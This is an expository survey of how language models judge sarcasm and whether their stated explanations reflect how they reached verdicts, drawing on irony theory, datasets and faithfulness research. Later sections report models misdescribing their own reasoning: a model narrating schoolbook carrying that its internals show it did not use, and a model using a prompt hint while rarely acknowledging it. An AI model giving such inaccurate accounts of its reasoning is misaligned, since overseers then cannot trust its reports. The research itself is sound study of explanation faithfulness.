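# How language models judge sarcasm, and whether their explanations reflect how they did it

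## Sarcasm judgements and what a faithful explanation would be

Sarcasm detection means deciding whether the writer of a text is sincere or is mocking something. Programs that measure opinion in social media posts make errors when they count mockery as praise, and *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) gives this as a reason for building sarcasm detectors. Large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text, can now judge whether a text is sarcastic and give a reason for their answer. That reason can misdescribe the computation that produced the answer, even when the answer is right.

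Two short posts show what judging sarcasm involves: "Thirty minutes late again. Best airline ever." and "Thirty minutes early again. Best airline ever." A competent reader takes the first as a complaint by someone who is annoyed, has been delayed before, and is mocking the airline with praise. The same reader takes the second as sincere. Since "Best airline ever" appears in both, the reader can't judge from those words alone, and has to use the knowledge that passengers dislike delays to work out what the writer wants to convey. Two texts like these, which differ in one element and should receive opposite verdicts, form a *minimal pair*. More context could still change the verdict, since a passenger whose early arrivals mean a long wait outside a locked office might post the second version as a complaint.

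Deciding whether a text is sarcastic is a *pragmatic judgement*, which means a judgement about what a speaker means in context, beyond what the words literally say. A guest makes the same kind of judgement when they understand "It's draughty in here" as a request to close the window. In *verbal irony*, the speaker does not endorse what the words literally say and expects at least some listeners to notice. *Sarcasm* is verbal irony aimed at a target, usually by saying something favourable and meaning the opposite. A model's *verdict* is its answer to whether a text is sarcastic, and its *self-explanation* is the reason it states for that verdict.

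### Three accounts of irony

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice treated irony as openly breaking the conversational rule against saying what you believe to be false. In his example, X betrays a friend's secret to a business rival, and the friend says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story. They see that the friend can't believe this but assume he still has a point to make, so they infer that he means the most obviously related claim, which is the negation of what he said.

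Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed instead that an ironic speaker echoes someone else's thought, or one of their own earlier thoughts, to mock it. On this account, the delayed passenger echoes the airline's advertising, or the hopes she had when she bought the ticket.

In *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig answered that the speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgement talking to an audience that isn't in on the act, and intends the real listeners to see through it. On this account, the passenger is pretending to be a delighted customer whom no sensible traveller would take seriously.

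The accounts disagree about whether irony conveys a proposition or an attitude. The airline post is a problem for the idea of opposite meaning, because the contradictory of "best airline ever" is only that some airline has been better, which is much weaker than the complaint a reader hears. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023) describe a related problem in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*. After a bad restaurant meal, one diner tells another, "The food is really succulent!" If her companion already knows that she disliked it, he learns nothing new from the opposite of her words, so her purpose must be to express scorn. She could also ask, "Did you remember to get their business card?", and she would then be asserting nothing that could have a contradictory. Grice himself later wrote that irony has to reflect a hostile or derogatory judgement or feeling.

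In *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) reasoned that irony needs something to echo if it works by echoing, but not if it works by reversing meaning. They found that readers were more likely to hear irony in "We are definitely lost!", said by a speaker who had found her way, when someone in the story had earlier said "We are getting lost!" This is evidence that opposite meaning doesn't fully explain irony. It is weaker evidence for echo over pretence, because an earlier remark also gives the speaker a character to play.

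These theories matter here because the large body of text used to train a language model very probably covers all of them. When a model explains that the writer means the opposite of the words, it repeats Grice's account, and when it mentions feigned enthusiasm, it borrows from the pretence account. Such explanations show that the model can produce a standard analysis of irony, but that analysis fits the late-flight post whatever computation produced the "yes".

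Listeners also have to tell irony from lying, since both involve saying something false on purpose. A liar wants the listener to believe the falsehood, while an ironist typically assumes that the listener knows better. Telling them apart requires *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review the human evidence, including a study by Filippova and Astington of children aged five, seven and nine. Children who were better at reasoning about what one person thinks another believes also tended to understand irony better, even after the researchers controlled for age, memory and vocabulary. This is a correlation, and theorists still dispute what explains it.

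### Whose judgement counts as correct

To score a model's verdict, researchers need a label for whether the text is sarcastic. That label can record what the author intended or what outside readers perceived, and the two often differ.

Oprea and Magdy built their dataset from tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, so the labels reflect intended sarcasm. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, along with an explanation of why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and a plain rephrasing of its message. A trained linguist discarded unclear cases, which left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. The linguist also sorted the sarcastic tweets into finer types, including 324 that were "sarcasm" in the narrow sense, because they criticised an addressee, and 245 that were "irony", because they did not obviously criticise anyone. A dataset's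 "sarcastic" label can therefore cover more than the dictionary sense of the word.

Three outside readers then judged each tweet in the test set, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority view. The readers scored an F-score of 0.616 against the authors' own labels. (The F-score combines the share of sarcastic tweets that were found with the share of tweets called sarcastic that really were; 1 is perfect.) Readers therefore miss some sarcasm that authors intend and see some that no author intended. The detection programs of that time did worse. None scored above 0.364 on this dataset, though they had scored up to 0.874 on older ones.

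Many older datasets were labelled more simply, by counting a post as sarcastic if it carried a tag such as #sarcasm. Writers add these tags themselves, but sometimes they do so to talk about sarcasm. They may also add a tag because readers would otherwise miss the joke. Oprea and Magdy checked one collection whose builders had removed the tags before showing the tweets to annotators. The annotators judged 58% of the tagged tweets to be non-sarcastic.

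Newer collections try to keep both kinds of label. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduced the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, in which 128 native English speakers responded to 40 described situations. The speakers rated how sarcastic their own responses were, and other people rated the same responses, on a six-point scale. Outside readers may also disagree among themselves. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 300 scenarios involving sarcasm, passive aggression and similar indirect speech. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is unanimity. They take this as a sign that such remarks have several valid readings. If they are right, some of a model's "errors" on such material are minority readings that a reasonable person could share.

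When test writers fix the intended reading in advance, the best current models do well, but scores vary widely between models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models 1,886 multiple-choice items in English and Chinese, covering irony, indirect requests, humour and five other phenomena. On short purpose-written irony items in English, with four options each, Gemini-3.5-Flash was right on 97%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 80%, Llama-3.3-70B on 65%, and the four models with eight billion parameters or fewer on about half. Irony in dialogue from a television comedy was harder for most of them. Gemini scored 95% and DeepSeek 85%, but the other six scored 35% to 50%, while ten native speakers averaged 85%. More than 84% of the models' wrong answers on the purpose-written irony items took the remark literally. On the Chinese comedy dialogue, literal readings made up 76% of the models'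 irony errors and 15% of the human ones. The test is a limited guide to sarcasm because it covers irony in general, offers ready-made interpretations, and includes no model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cao and colleagues also switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of the models that have it.

### From text to verdict

An explanation is supposed to describe how a model reached its answer, whereas an accuracy score reflects only the answer itself. Judging the explanation therefore requires some idea of how the model gets from reading a post to calling it sarcastic.

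A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network then revises these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the list for one position takes in information from other positions, so the numbers for "best" come to depend on the surrounding text. The list for a position at a given layer is called a *hidden state*.

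Most chat models pass information only from earlier words to later ones. If everything before the post is the same, the hidden states at "Thirty minutes" are therefore identical in the two versions of the airline post. They diverge at "late" and "early", and every later state can differ, including those at "Best airline ever". This makes the pair useful for tracing why the model answers differently, because the difference has to start at the changed word and pass forward from there.

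At the last position, the final layer's hidden state yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Write *z*(yes) and *z*(no) for the scores of the two possible answers. The model converts scores to probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and dividing by the total over the vocabulary. The total cancels when one compares the two answers, which leaves

log [ P(yes) / P(no) ] = *z*(yes) − *z*(no).

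If "yes" scores 2 points higher than "no", it is about 7.4 times as probable. The verdict is whichever answer scores higher, but the gap between the scores is more informative, because a change to the post can narrow the gap considerably without reversing the verdict. Researchers often fix the wording just before the answer so that they can compare the two scores directly. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a study of pragmatic reasoning and theory of mind in language models, does this for indirect replies by ending the prompt with "The response is", with "direct" and "indirect" as the options.

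Researchers use two tools to look inside this process. One is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states. The researcher runs many posts through the model and stores the hidden states from one layer. They then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict a property of each post, such as whether the event it describes is unwelcome. If the formula also works on new posts, the hidden states contain that information. The model may still not use it to reach its verdict, since a network can represent many things about a text that don't affect a given answer.

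An *intervention* tests directly whether the model uses a piece of information. The researcher deliberately changes an input or an internal value and checks whether the verdict changes. Replacing "late" with "early" is an intervention on the input. To intervene internally, the researcher could run the model on the early-flight post, overwrite the hidden state at "early" with the one recorded at "late", and let the computation continue. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", something in the copied state was enough to change the verdict, but the experiment alone does not identify what.

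### Explanations written after the verdict, and reasoning written before it

When a model first answers "yes" and then gives its reason, the reason cannot have caused the answer. The model generates the reason word by word from the post, the question and its own "yes". It can still draw on the hidden states that the network computed for the post, so an accurate explanation is possible in principle. But the model was also trained on many explanations of jokes and sarcastic remarks that people have written, and it can write a good explanation using only what it learned from them.

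A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it gives its verdict. The model computes each word from the text before it, so the written reasons can influence the answer. Cao and colleagues tested this by first asking for reasoning and then presenting the question again with the reasoning attached. Step-by-step prompts raised the average English accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 53% to 58%, lowered that of Qwen3-8B by about a point and left Gemini-3.5-Flash near 93%. Asking about the speaker's mental state and intent reduced the share of literal errors, whereas general step-by-step prompts slightly increased it. The extra text clearly altered some verdicts, but this does not establish that the model followed the argument as written.

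### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of this research depends on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between two qualities, either of which an explanation can have without the other. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

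Suppose a model answers "yes" to the late-flight post and explains that the praise for the airline must be mocking because it comes straight after a reported delay. Almost anyone would find this explanation plausible. Suppose also that "best … ever" appeared mostly in sarcastic posts in the model's training data, and that this phrase alone determines its answer. The model would then still answer "yes" if "late" were changed to "early". The explanation is unfaithful, because the delay it cites played no part in the answer.

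Suppose another model answers "yes" to the early-flight post and explains that early arrival is a nuisance, so the praise must be mocking. The writer in fact meant the praise sincerely. The model's answer changes to "no" when the post adds that early landings give the writer an extra half-hour with her children. It also changes to "no" after an intervention on the hidden states that represent the arrival as unwelcome. As far as these tests show, the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, although it is wrong about the writer. It is the more useful of the two explanations for anyone who wants to repair the model, because it shows where the model went wrong.

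Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from cases of this kind that human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness. People do not know how the model reached its answer; if they did, they would not need the explanation. Correct labels cannot measure faithfulness either, because a sound explanation method must also explain the model's wrong predictions. Researchers can therefore ask whether an explanation of a sarcasm judgement is faithful even when the post's author and its readers disagree about whether the post is sarcastic.

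Jacovi and Goldberg also reject usefulness as a test of faithfulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about what influenced the model. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous where a decision affects someone's rights. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with a convincing but unfaithful reason, and call this possibly the worst case.

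Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests used to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so an explanation method fails if it gives different accounts of two such models. Others assume that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. The remaining tests treat an explanation as a claim about which words matter, and assume that each word contributes independently. In these tests, researchers erase the words that supposedly mattered most and see whether the prediction changes.

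The assumption that words contribute independently fits sarcasm badly. In "Thirty minutes late again. Best airline ever." the sarcasm comes from combining the two sentences. Deleting the second leaves an ordinary complaint, and deleting the first leaves ordinary praise. Erasing a single word also tends to leave broken text, such as "Thirty minutes again", and a model's judgement may change because the text is broken rather than because the word's meaning is gone. Replacing "late" with "early" avoids this problem because both versions are normal English.

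Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input, rather than treating it as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find some input on which the two differ, and collecting such counterexamples does not help a user decide when to rely on the method. A model's self-explanations might be reliable for short posts in which praise follows an obvious misfortune, and much less reliable for dry remarks between colleagues, which readers themselves disagree about.

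## The explanations models give and how they are graded

Language models give a small set of reasons when they explain why a text is sarcastic. The most familiar is a clash between favourable words and a bad situation. *FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) pairs figurative sentences with explanations, and one of its sarcastic sentences begins "It's so pleasant to have to hear my next door neighbors argue". According to its explanation, arguing neighbours disturb people, so anyone who finds them pleasant can't be describing them accurately.

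Models also commonly cite exaggeration as a reason for calling something sarcastic. In *Target-Augmented Shared Fusion-based Multimodal Sarcasm Explanation Generation*, Goel, Chauhan and Akhtar (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a photo from a baseball game with the caption "man that netting is just ruining my view". The model wrote that the sarcasm lay in an exaggerated complaint about a net that is there for safety. Models also name the target of the sarcasm. In *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, a study of memes by Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-72B described one meme as "mocking the concept of age-related restrictions on simple pleasures".

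Some explanations appeal to knowledge that the writer and readers share. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested a model on a post that likened a real case to a badly written episode of *Crime Patrol*. The model ran a web search, found that the show is an Indian true-crime series, and explained that the comparison mocks the case as unrealistic.

Some of this vocabulary comes from the prompt. One prompt in *Nek Minit* asks whether the author is pretending to have a certain attitude, and a published answer describes the author as "feigning serious inquiry". Such an answer is weak evidence that the model would have raised the idea of pretence unprompted.

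### Where the reference explanations come from

Researchers usually grade an explanation by comparing it with a reference that a person has written or approved. The FLUTE dataset is the main source of such references for sarcasm in American English. To build it, Chakrabarty and colleagues started with plain sentences about unpleasant events. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased each one and put the emotion into words, for instance by calling the neighbours' arguments annoying. Crowd workers then made the paraphrase sarcastic with as few changes as possible, often by changing one word, such as "annoying" to "pleasant". This produced 2,678 sarcastic sentences, each contradicting a literal one.

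GPT-3 also drafted the explanations. It received both sentences and the label "contradiction", and had to explain why the label was right. Three experts checked every draft and edited 21% of those in the part of the collection that covers sarcasm and literal paraphrases. The reference explanations are therefore mostly machine-written and human-approved, and they mostly explain why a cheerful word doesn't suit a misfortune. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of sarcasm, including understatement, would need different explanations. Some later projects involve people even less. *MuVaC* (2026), for example, uses ChatGPT-4o to produce explanations for MUStARD, a set of television dialogues.

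For *Nek Minit*, two authors wrote reference explanations for sarcastic texts from BESSTIE, an existing collection of Australian and Indian English. The Australian author explained 150 Australian texts and the Indian author explained 150 Indian ones, both in a format close to FLUTE's.

### Scores for three varieties of English

Singh and colleagues added 150 sarcastic sentences from FLUTE and ran all 450 texts through two fairly small open models, Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. The models could explain the sarcasm, answer that the text was not sarcastic, or answer that they needed more context. Only an explanation counted as correct.

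Two further scores measure the quality of the explanation itself. For the *similarity* score, a program turns the model's explanation and the human one into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists match, with 1 as the maximum. For the *judge* score, GPT-4o rates the model's explanation from 0 to 5, given the text and the human explanation. A 5 means the explanation is "highly aligned with human interpretation".

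The table gives accuracy, similarity and judge score, in that order. The "plain" prompt only states the task, while the "stepwise" prompt (pragmatic metacognitive prompting) asks the model to do several stages of analysis before answering.

| Variety | Gemma, plain | Gemma, stepwise | Llama, plain | Llama, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.97 / 0.51 / 4.70 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 4.92 | 0.61 / 0.35 / 2.94 | 0.90 / 0.38 / 3.97 |
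| Australian | 0.70 / 0.40 / 2.92 | 0.94 / 0.49 / 3.98 | 0.55 / 0.33 / 2.28 | 0.92 / 0.41 / 3.20 |
| Indian | 0.59 / 0.49 / 2.62 | 0.91 / 0.63 / 3.76 | 0.49 / 0.41 / 1.62 | 0.79 / 0.52 / 2.47 |

With the plain prompt, both models did best on American English and worst on Indian English. The variety of English may not be the only cause, because the American sentences were made to order by swapping words, while the others came from Reddit posts and comments. Missing knowledge clearly matters for the Indian texts. Gemma output a request for more context on 43 of the 150 Indian texts, and that number fell to 4 when Singh and colleagues gave it web search.

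Every text in the study is sarcastic, so the accuracy figures measure how much sarcasm the models catch but not how often they would find it in a sincere remark. A program that explained everything it saw as sarcasm would score 1.00. This matters most for the stepwise prompt, which asks the model to draft an explanation of "why the text is sarcastic" before giving a final answer. Gemma's rise from 0.70 to 0.94 on Australian texts could reflect better understanding or a greater readiness to call things sarcastic, and the study would need sincere texts to tell which.

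The meme study includes sincere items, and its results suggest that the worry is justified. Of the 1,500 memes in its sarcasm test, 696 are labeled sarcastic, so calling every meme sarcastic would give an F-score of 0.634. The eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested, including a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored between 0.626 and 0.635, about the same as that baseline.

The explanation scores have weaknesses too. When Singh and colleagues put five examples from FLUTE in the prompt, Gemma's similarity score on American texts rose from 0.51 to 0.63, while the judge score barely changed, from 4.70 to 4.74. Gemma had probably picked up FLUTE's phrasing from the examples. With the stepwise prompt, Gemma's explanations for Indian texts had the highest similarity score among the three varieties but the lowest judge score.

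The judge score may also have risen more because Gemma detected more of the sarcasm than because it explained it better. If missed texts count as zero in the average, dividing the judge score by the accuracy gives the average score for the texts Gemma did explain. For the Australian texts, this is about 4.2 with either prompt, which would mean that the stepwise prompt led Gemma to explain more texts but hardly improved its explanations.

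### What human raters preferred

Goel and colleagues used sarcastic social media posts that combine an image and a caption, each with a human-written explanation. They built a small model called TURBO, trained it on such explanations, and included the target of the sarcasm in its input. Twenty people then rated, from 1 to 5, the explanations that TURBO, an earlier specialised model and three general-purpose models gave for 20 posts.

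Human raters gave GPT-4o mini 4.46 and TURBO 3.80 for how well their explanations captured the intended meaning. Automatic scores put them in the opposite order. On BLEU-1, which counts the words an explanation shares with the reference, TURBO scored 57 and GPT-4o mini 19. TURBO had learned to write in the style of the references, but the raters cared more about whether the explanation conveyed what the post meant. The human ratings are rough because they cover only 20 posts, but the BLEU-1 gap is so large, and so clearly in the wrong direction, that shared wording is a poor guide to quality here.

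GPT-4o mini did well on a post that greeted a heart attack at McDonald's with "oh wow" and "no way". It explained that the post is ironic because a heart attack is to be expected in a place that serves such unhealthy food. TURBO treated the writer's feigned surprise as real. In the baseball post, according to Goel and colleagues, the writer is mocking people who object to safety nets, and the hashtag "whyisthisadebate" supports this reading. GPT-4o mini's explanation attributed the complaint to the writer and said the writer cares more about the view than about protection. TURBO's explanation said only that the netting isn't ruining the view. Goel and colleagues count this as correct, although it does little more than negate the caption and leaves out the people the writer is mocking.

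### Right verdicts with wrong reasons, and the reverse

The baseball explanation is right that the text is sarcastic but wrong about the point of the sarcasm. *Nek Minit* takes its title from a text that led to the same mistake: "Whitlam wanted to shut it down did he not? Nek Minit". Gough Whitlam was an Australian prime minister, and "nek minit" is slang for a sudden turn of events. In the human explanation, the writer is making fun of Whitlam's removal from office before he could do anything. The model correctly called the text sarcastic but said the slang dismisses the issue as trivial.

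The clearest recent figures on how often models give wrong reasons for correct judgments come from puns, where graders can check whether the explanation identifies the right pair of words or meanings. *Pun Unintended* (2025) looked only at puns the models correctly recognised. Mistral and Qwen gave wrong reasons for up to 40% of them, and GPT-4o, Gemini and R1 for at least 20%. Sarcasm seldom has a single correct explanation of that kind, so these rates may not apply to sarcasm.

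An older estimate for sarcasm comes from the FLUTE experiments, in which Chakrabarty and colleagues trained T5, a three-billion-parameter model, to give a label and an explanation together. It labelled 91.6% of the sarcasm test items correctly. The figure fell to 56.2% when the explanation also had to score above 60 out of 100 for similarity to the reference, measured automatically. Nearly four in ten correct labels came with an explanation that missed this threshold. Crowd workers rated the explanations more favourably, fully agreeing that the explanation justified the answer in 75% of their judgements on a sample of 50 items. Some low-scoring explanations were probably sound but worded differently from the reference.

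Explanations can also be rated highly when the model's verdict counts as wrong. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators rate explanations of 90 memes. They describe two memes that models called sarcastic but the dataset labels "not sarcastic". The annotators agreed that both explanations met all of the study's criteria, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the labels may only record the majority's reading. They also describe a motivational meme that Qwen2.5-VL-72B labelled sarcastic while explaining that the meme contained no sarcasm. They do not estimate how common such cases are.

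Training can encourage such mismatches. *SarcasmMiner* (2026), which trains models to detect sarcasm in speech and video, warns that rewarding only correct labels may lead a model to produce them without reliable justification, so it adds a separate reward for valid reasoning. *ProCrit* (2026) grades reasoning about images and captions from 0 to 2, and gives 0 for treating any contrast between the two as proof of sarcasm. But its grader judges whether the reasoning fits the post, which doesn't show whether the model used that reasoning to reach its label.

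### Why the grades measure plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies to all of these grades, because none of them is based on how the model reached its verdict. *Nek Minit* gives its judge, GPT-4o, the text and two explanations of it. TURBO's raters saw posts and explanations, and a word-overlap score uses only the explanations.

Suppose a model calls every text sarcastic and is also good at explaining jokes. On the 450 texts in *Nek Minit*, its accuracy would be 1.00, and the judge could give its explanations a 5. It might write that the author praises something unpleasant. That could be an excellent reading of the text but a false account of the verdict, since the model would have called sincere praise sarcastic too. If the model instead explained that it calls everything sarcastic, that would be true, but the judge would have to give it 0, the grade for an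 irrelevant explanation.

Models often write explanations for verdicts they did not reach. GPT-3 received the label before it drafted the FLUTE explanations. TURBO is given only sarcastic posts, so it never decides whether a post is sarcastic. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes*, asked 12 models to score 2,409 image-and-text posts once from a sarcastic perspective and once from a literal one, and to give a rationale each time. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly, told it the correct answers, and had it explain them. They then used these explanations as worked examples in later prompts. On average, they helped the model more than its explanations of its own wrong answers did.

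A good grade on an explanation shows that the model can explain the joke. A model that can do this may often have understood the joke and used that understanding to judge the text, but the grade can't show that it did so for a particular verdict.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to grading how an explanation relates to the model's label, because one of their criteria is whether the two are consistent. The explanation that denied any sarcasm in a meme the model had labelled sarcastic fails this check, and it can hardly describe why the model chose that label. Passing the check shows much less, because the model wrote its explanation after the label and could have made it fit. Zhou and colleagues also grade "faithfulness", but they use the word to mean that the explanation invents nothing about the meme.

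These grades therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Researchers differ in how clearly they say so. Chakrabarty and colleagues state that they did not set out to study faithfulness. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) says that few systems transparently explain their decision-making, and proposes explaining the contrast or context that makes a text ironic. Those explanations can help a reader who has missed the irony, but they describe the text rather than how the model reached its judgment.

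Low grades are equally ambiguous about whether an explanation is faithful. The Whitlam explanation gets the joke wrong, but it would still be faithful if the model called the text sarcastic because it took "nek minit" as a dismissive shrug. The judge would give it the same grade whether or not that was the model's reason.

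## Three views of what the explanations show

Researchers disagree about how much a model's convincing explanation of its verdict reveals about how it reached that verdict. Some argue that the model composes the explanation afterwards, so it is no evidence of how the verdict arose. Others think the explanation carries real information about the verdict, even if it leaves things out. A third group argues that faithfulness is the wrong test, or one that nobody can yet apply, and that people should judge explanations by what the explanations let them do. The main works on all sides draw their evidence from arithmetic, medical records, moral dilemmas and human psychology rather than sarcasm, so we have to infer how their arguments apply to the airline posts.

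### The explanation as an afterthought

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that models can't explain their outputs because of how they produce text. If a model answers "yes" to the late-flight post and a user asks why, it produces the reason the same way it produced the "yes", by predicting one token after another. Nothing in that process looks up the hidden states, weights or training examples behind the verdict. Sarkar reserves the word "explanation" for an account that draws on facts of this kind. If the model has no access to them while it writes, he argues, its answer can't reflect them. Asking for the verdict and the reason in a single prompt may change both, but it doesn't give the model access to those facts.

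Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they supposedly describe. He thinks even "rationalisation" is too generous a word, since it suggests that the model reflected on its answer. He describes them as "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications".

If the explanations don't draw on how the model reached its verdict, their quality can come from the explanations of jokes in its training text. GPT-3 drafted the explanations in the FLUTE dataset for verdicts that were not its own, so a model can write a good explanation without any information about how a verdict was reached.

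Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a network computes many things at once, and several routes can lead to the same answer, whereas a written account follows one route step by step. To find the square root of 144, a model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run through a procedure and match the question to similar ones, all at the same time. They are writing about reasoning that comes before an answer, but the point also applies to reasons given afterwards. In the airline post, the delay, the word "again" and the phrase "best … ever" might all push the answer towards "yes", while the explanation mentions only the delay.

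Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful explanation. Its reasoning must be sound, the answer must depend on the stated reasons, and the explanation must include all the relevant causes. If replacing a stated reason with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer, that reason was irrelevant. The demand for sound reasoning makes this standard stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, so some of the disagreement about faithfulness is about what the word means. A model that called every post containing "best … ever" sarcastic, and gave the phrase as its reason, would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not by Barez and colleagues'.

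### How a model adds, and how it says it adds

One of the clearest cases of a model misdescribing its own computation comes from arithmetic, and Barez and colleagues cite it. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. They then traced the answer back through the network with an attribution graph, a map of how the model's internal features influence one another and the output. (A *feature* is a direction in the hidden states that ideally corresponds to one concept.)

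The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit, using what amounts to a memorised addition table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph showed no sign of carrying. The researchers also traced the "95" within this longer conversation and found the same features active, so the model had not switched to the school method.

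The way models learn explains this mismatch. Training adjusted the model's weights until it added correctly, by whatever means worked. It learned separately to explain addition, by imitating explanations that people had written, and nothing forced those explanations to match the method it used.

The explanation was right that the network combined the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but wrong about how it got the rest of the answer. Other models seem to add in other unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. If they are right, the school method would misdescribe those models too.

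### Human reports about judgements

People also give fluent but mistaken accounts of their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which something had influenced people's behaviour or opinions, and compared the effects with the people's own accounts.

In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to. Their opinions moved towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held their new opinion all along. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

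In another, by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of them while hearing a steady beat they believed was their own heartbeat. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same beat but did not think it was a heartbeat. But when asked, they did not report being any less afraid of snakes.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgement by drawing on general ideas about cause and effect to name a likely cause, rather than by remembering how they made it. Such explanations are accurate only by coincidence, when the real cause is also noticeable and plausible. If models work in a similar way, a model asked about the late-flight post will cite the delay because it seems a likely cause, even if the words "best … ever" decided the verdict.

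*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical conclusion that many readers have drawn from Nisbett and Wilson. It argues that a mental process is different from its causes, so failing to identify the causes doesn't show that people can't observe the process. This argument may support some human introspection, but it does less to support a model's explanations of its sarcasm judgments. When a model cites the delay, it makes a claim about what caused its verdict, and Nisbett and Wilson found that kind of claim unreliable in people.

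### What a model can draw on when it explains

The strongest objection to Sarkar's argument is that a model has access to some of what produced its verdict. While it writes an explanation, it can still use the hidden states at "late", at "Best airline ever" and at the position where it computed its "yes". This access is limited because each layer can use only the hidden states that entered that same layer at earlier positions. The early layers therefore can't use what the late layers computed for the verdict, though the late layers can.

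Sarkar's side can answer that having access to information doesn't mean using it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had access to the hidden states from the sum when it explained its addition, and it still described the school method. But that example may not apply to sarcasm, because the researchers asked the model *how* it had added, which is a question about internal steps. A user who asks *why* a post is sarcastic usually wants to know what in the post mattered. A model could be unable to describe its steps and still be right that its judgment depended on the delay.

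Another objection concerns the evidence that models hide their reasons. In a common test, researchers put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In results that Barez and colleagues cite, models usually chose the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out much of what a network computes. On multi-step reasoning questions, they found that many of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half of them for some models.

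Barez and colleagues don't expect an explanation to match the computation piece by piece, so they allow for some omissions. They can still insist that some omissions matter more than others. If a hint changed the answer, leaving it out hides what a reader would want to know. An explanation of the airline verdict could skip many details without harm, but not the phrase that decided the answer.

### The explanation as information about the verdict

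The positive case rests on predicting models' behavior as well as on access to hidden states. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose a model's explanation is that it called the late-flight post sarcastic because praise followed a delay. An observer should then expect it to answer "no" to the early-flight version. If it does, the explanation gave the observer accurate information about the model.

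Mayne and colleagues compare this with established methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a particular input. People value these explanations mainly because they show how the model treats similar cases. A self-explanation can show this too, and because it uses words, it can express combinations that a list of important inputs would miss, such as "The praise is mocking because of the delay".

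They also argue that older tests are becoming less useful. These tests use misleading hints or look for mistakes in reasoning, so they depend on failures that become rarer as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, there is nothing to measure. Changing a relevant fact avoids this problem, because any competent model should change its answers in response.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict how it would answer questions about patients, employees, moral dilemmas and similar subjects. But any sensible explanation might help, even one the model didn't write. We would expect this on Nisbett and Wilson's account, because a good guess about the likely cause is often right.

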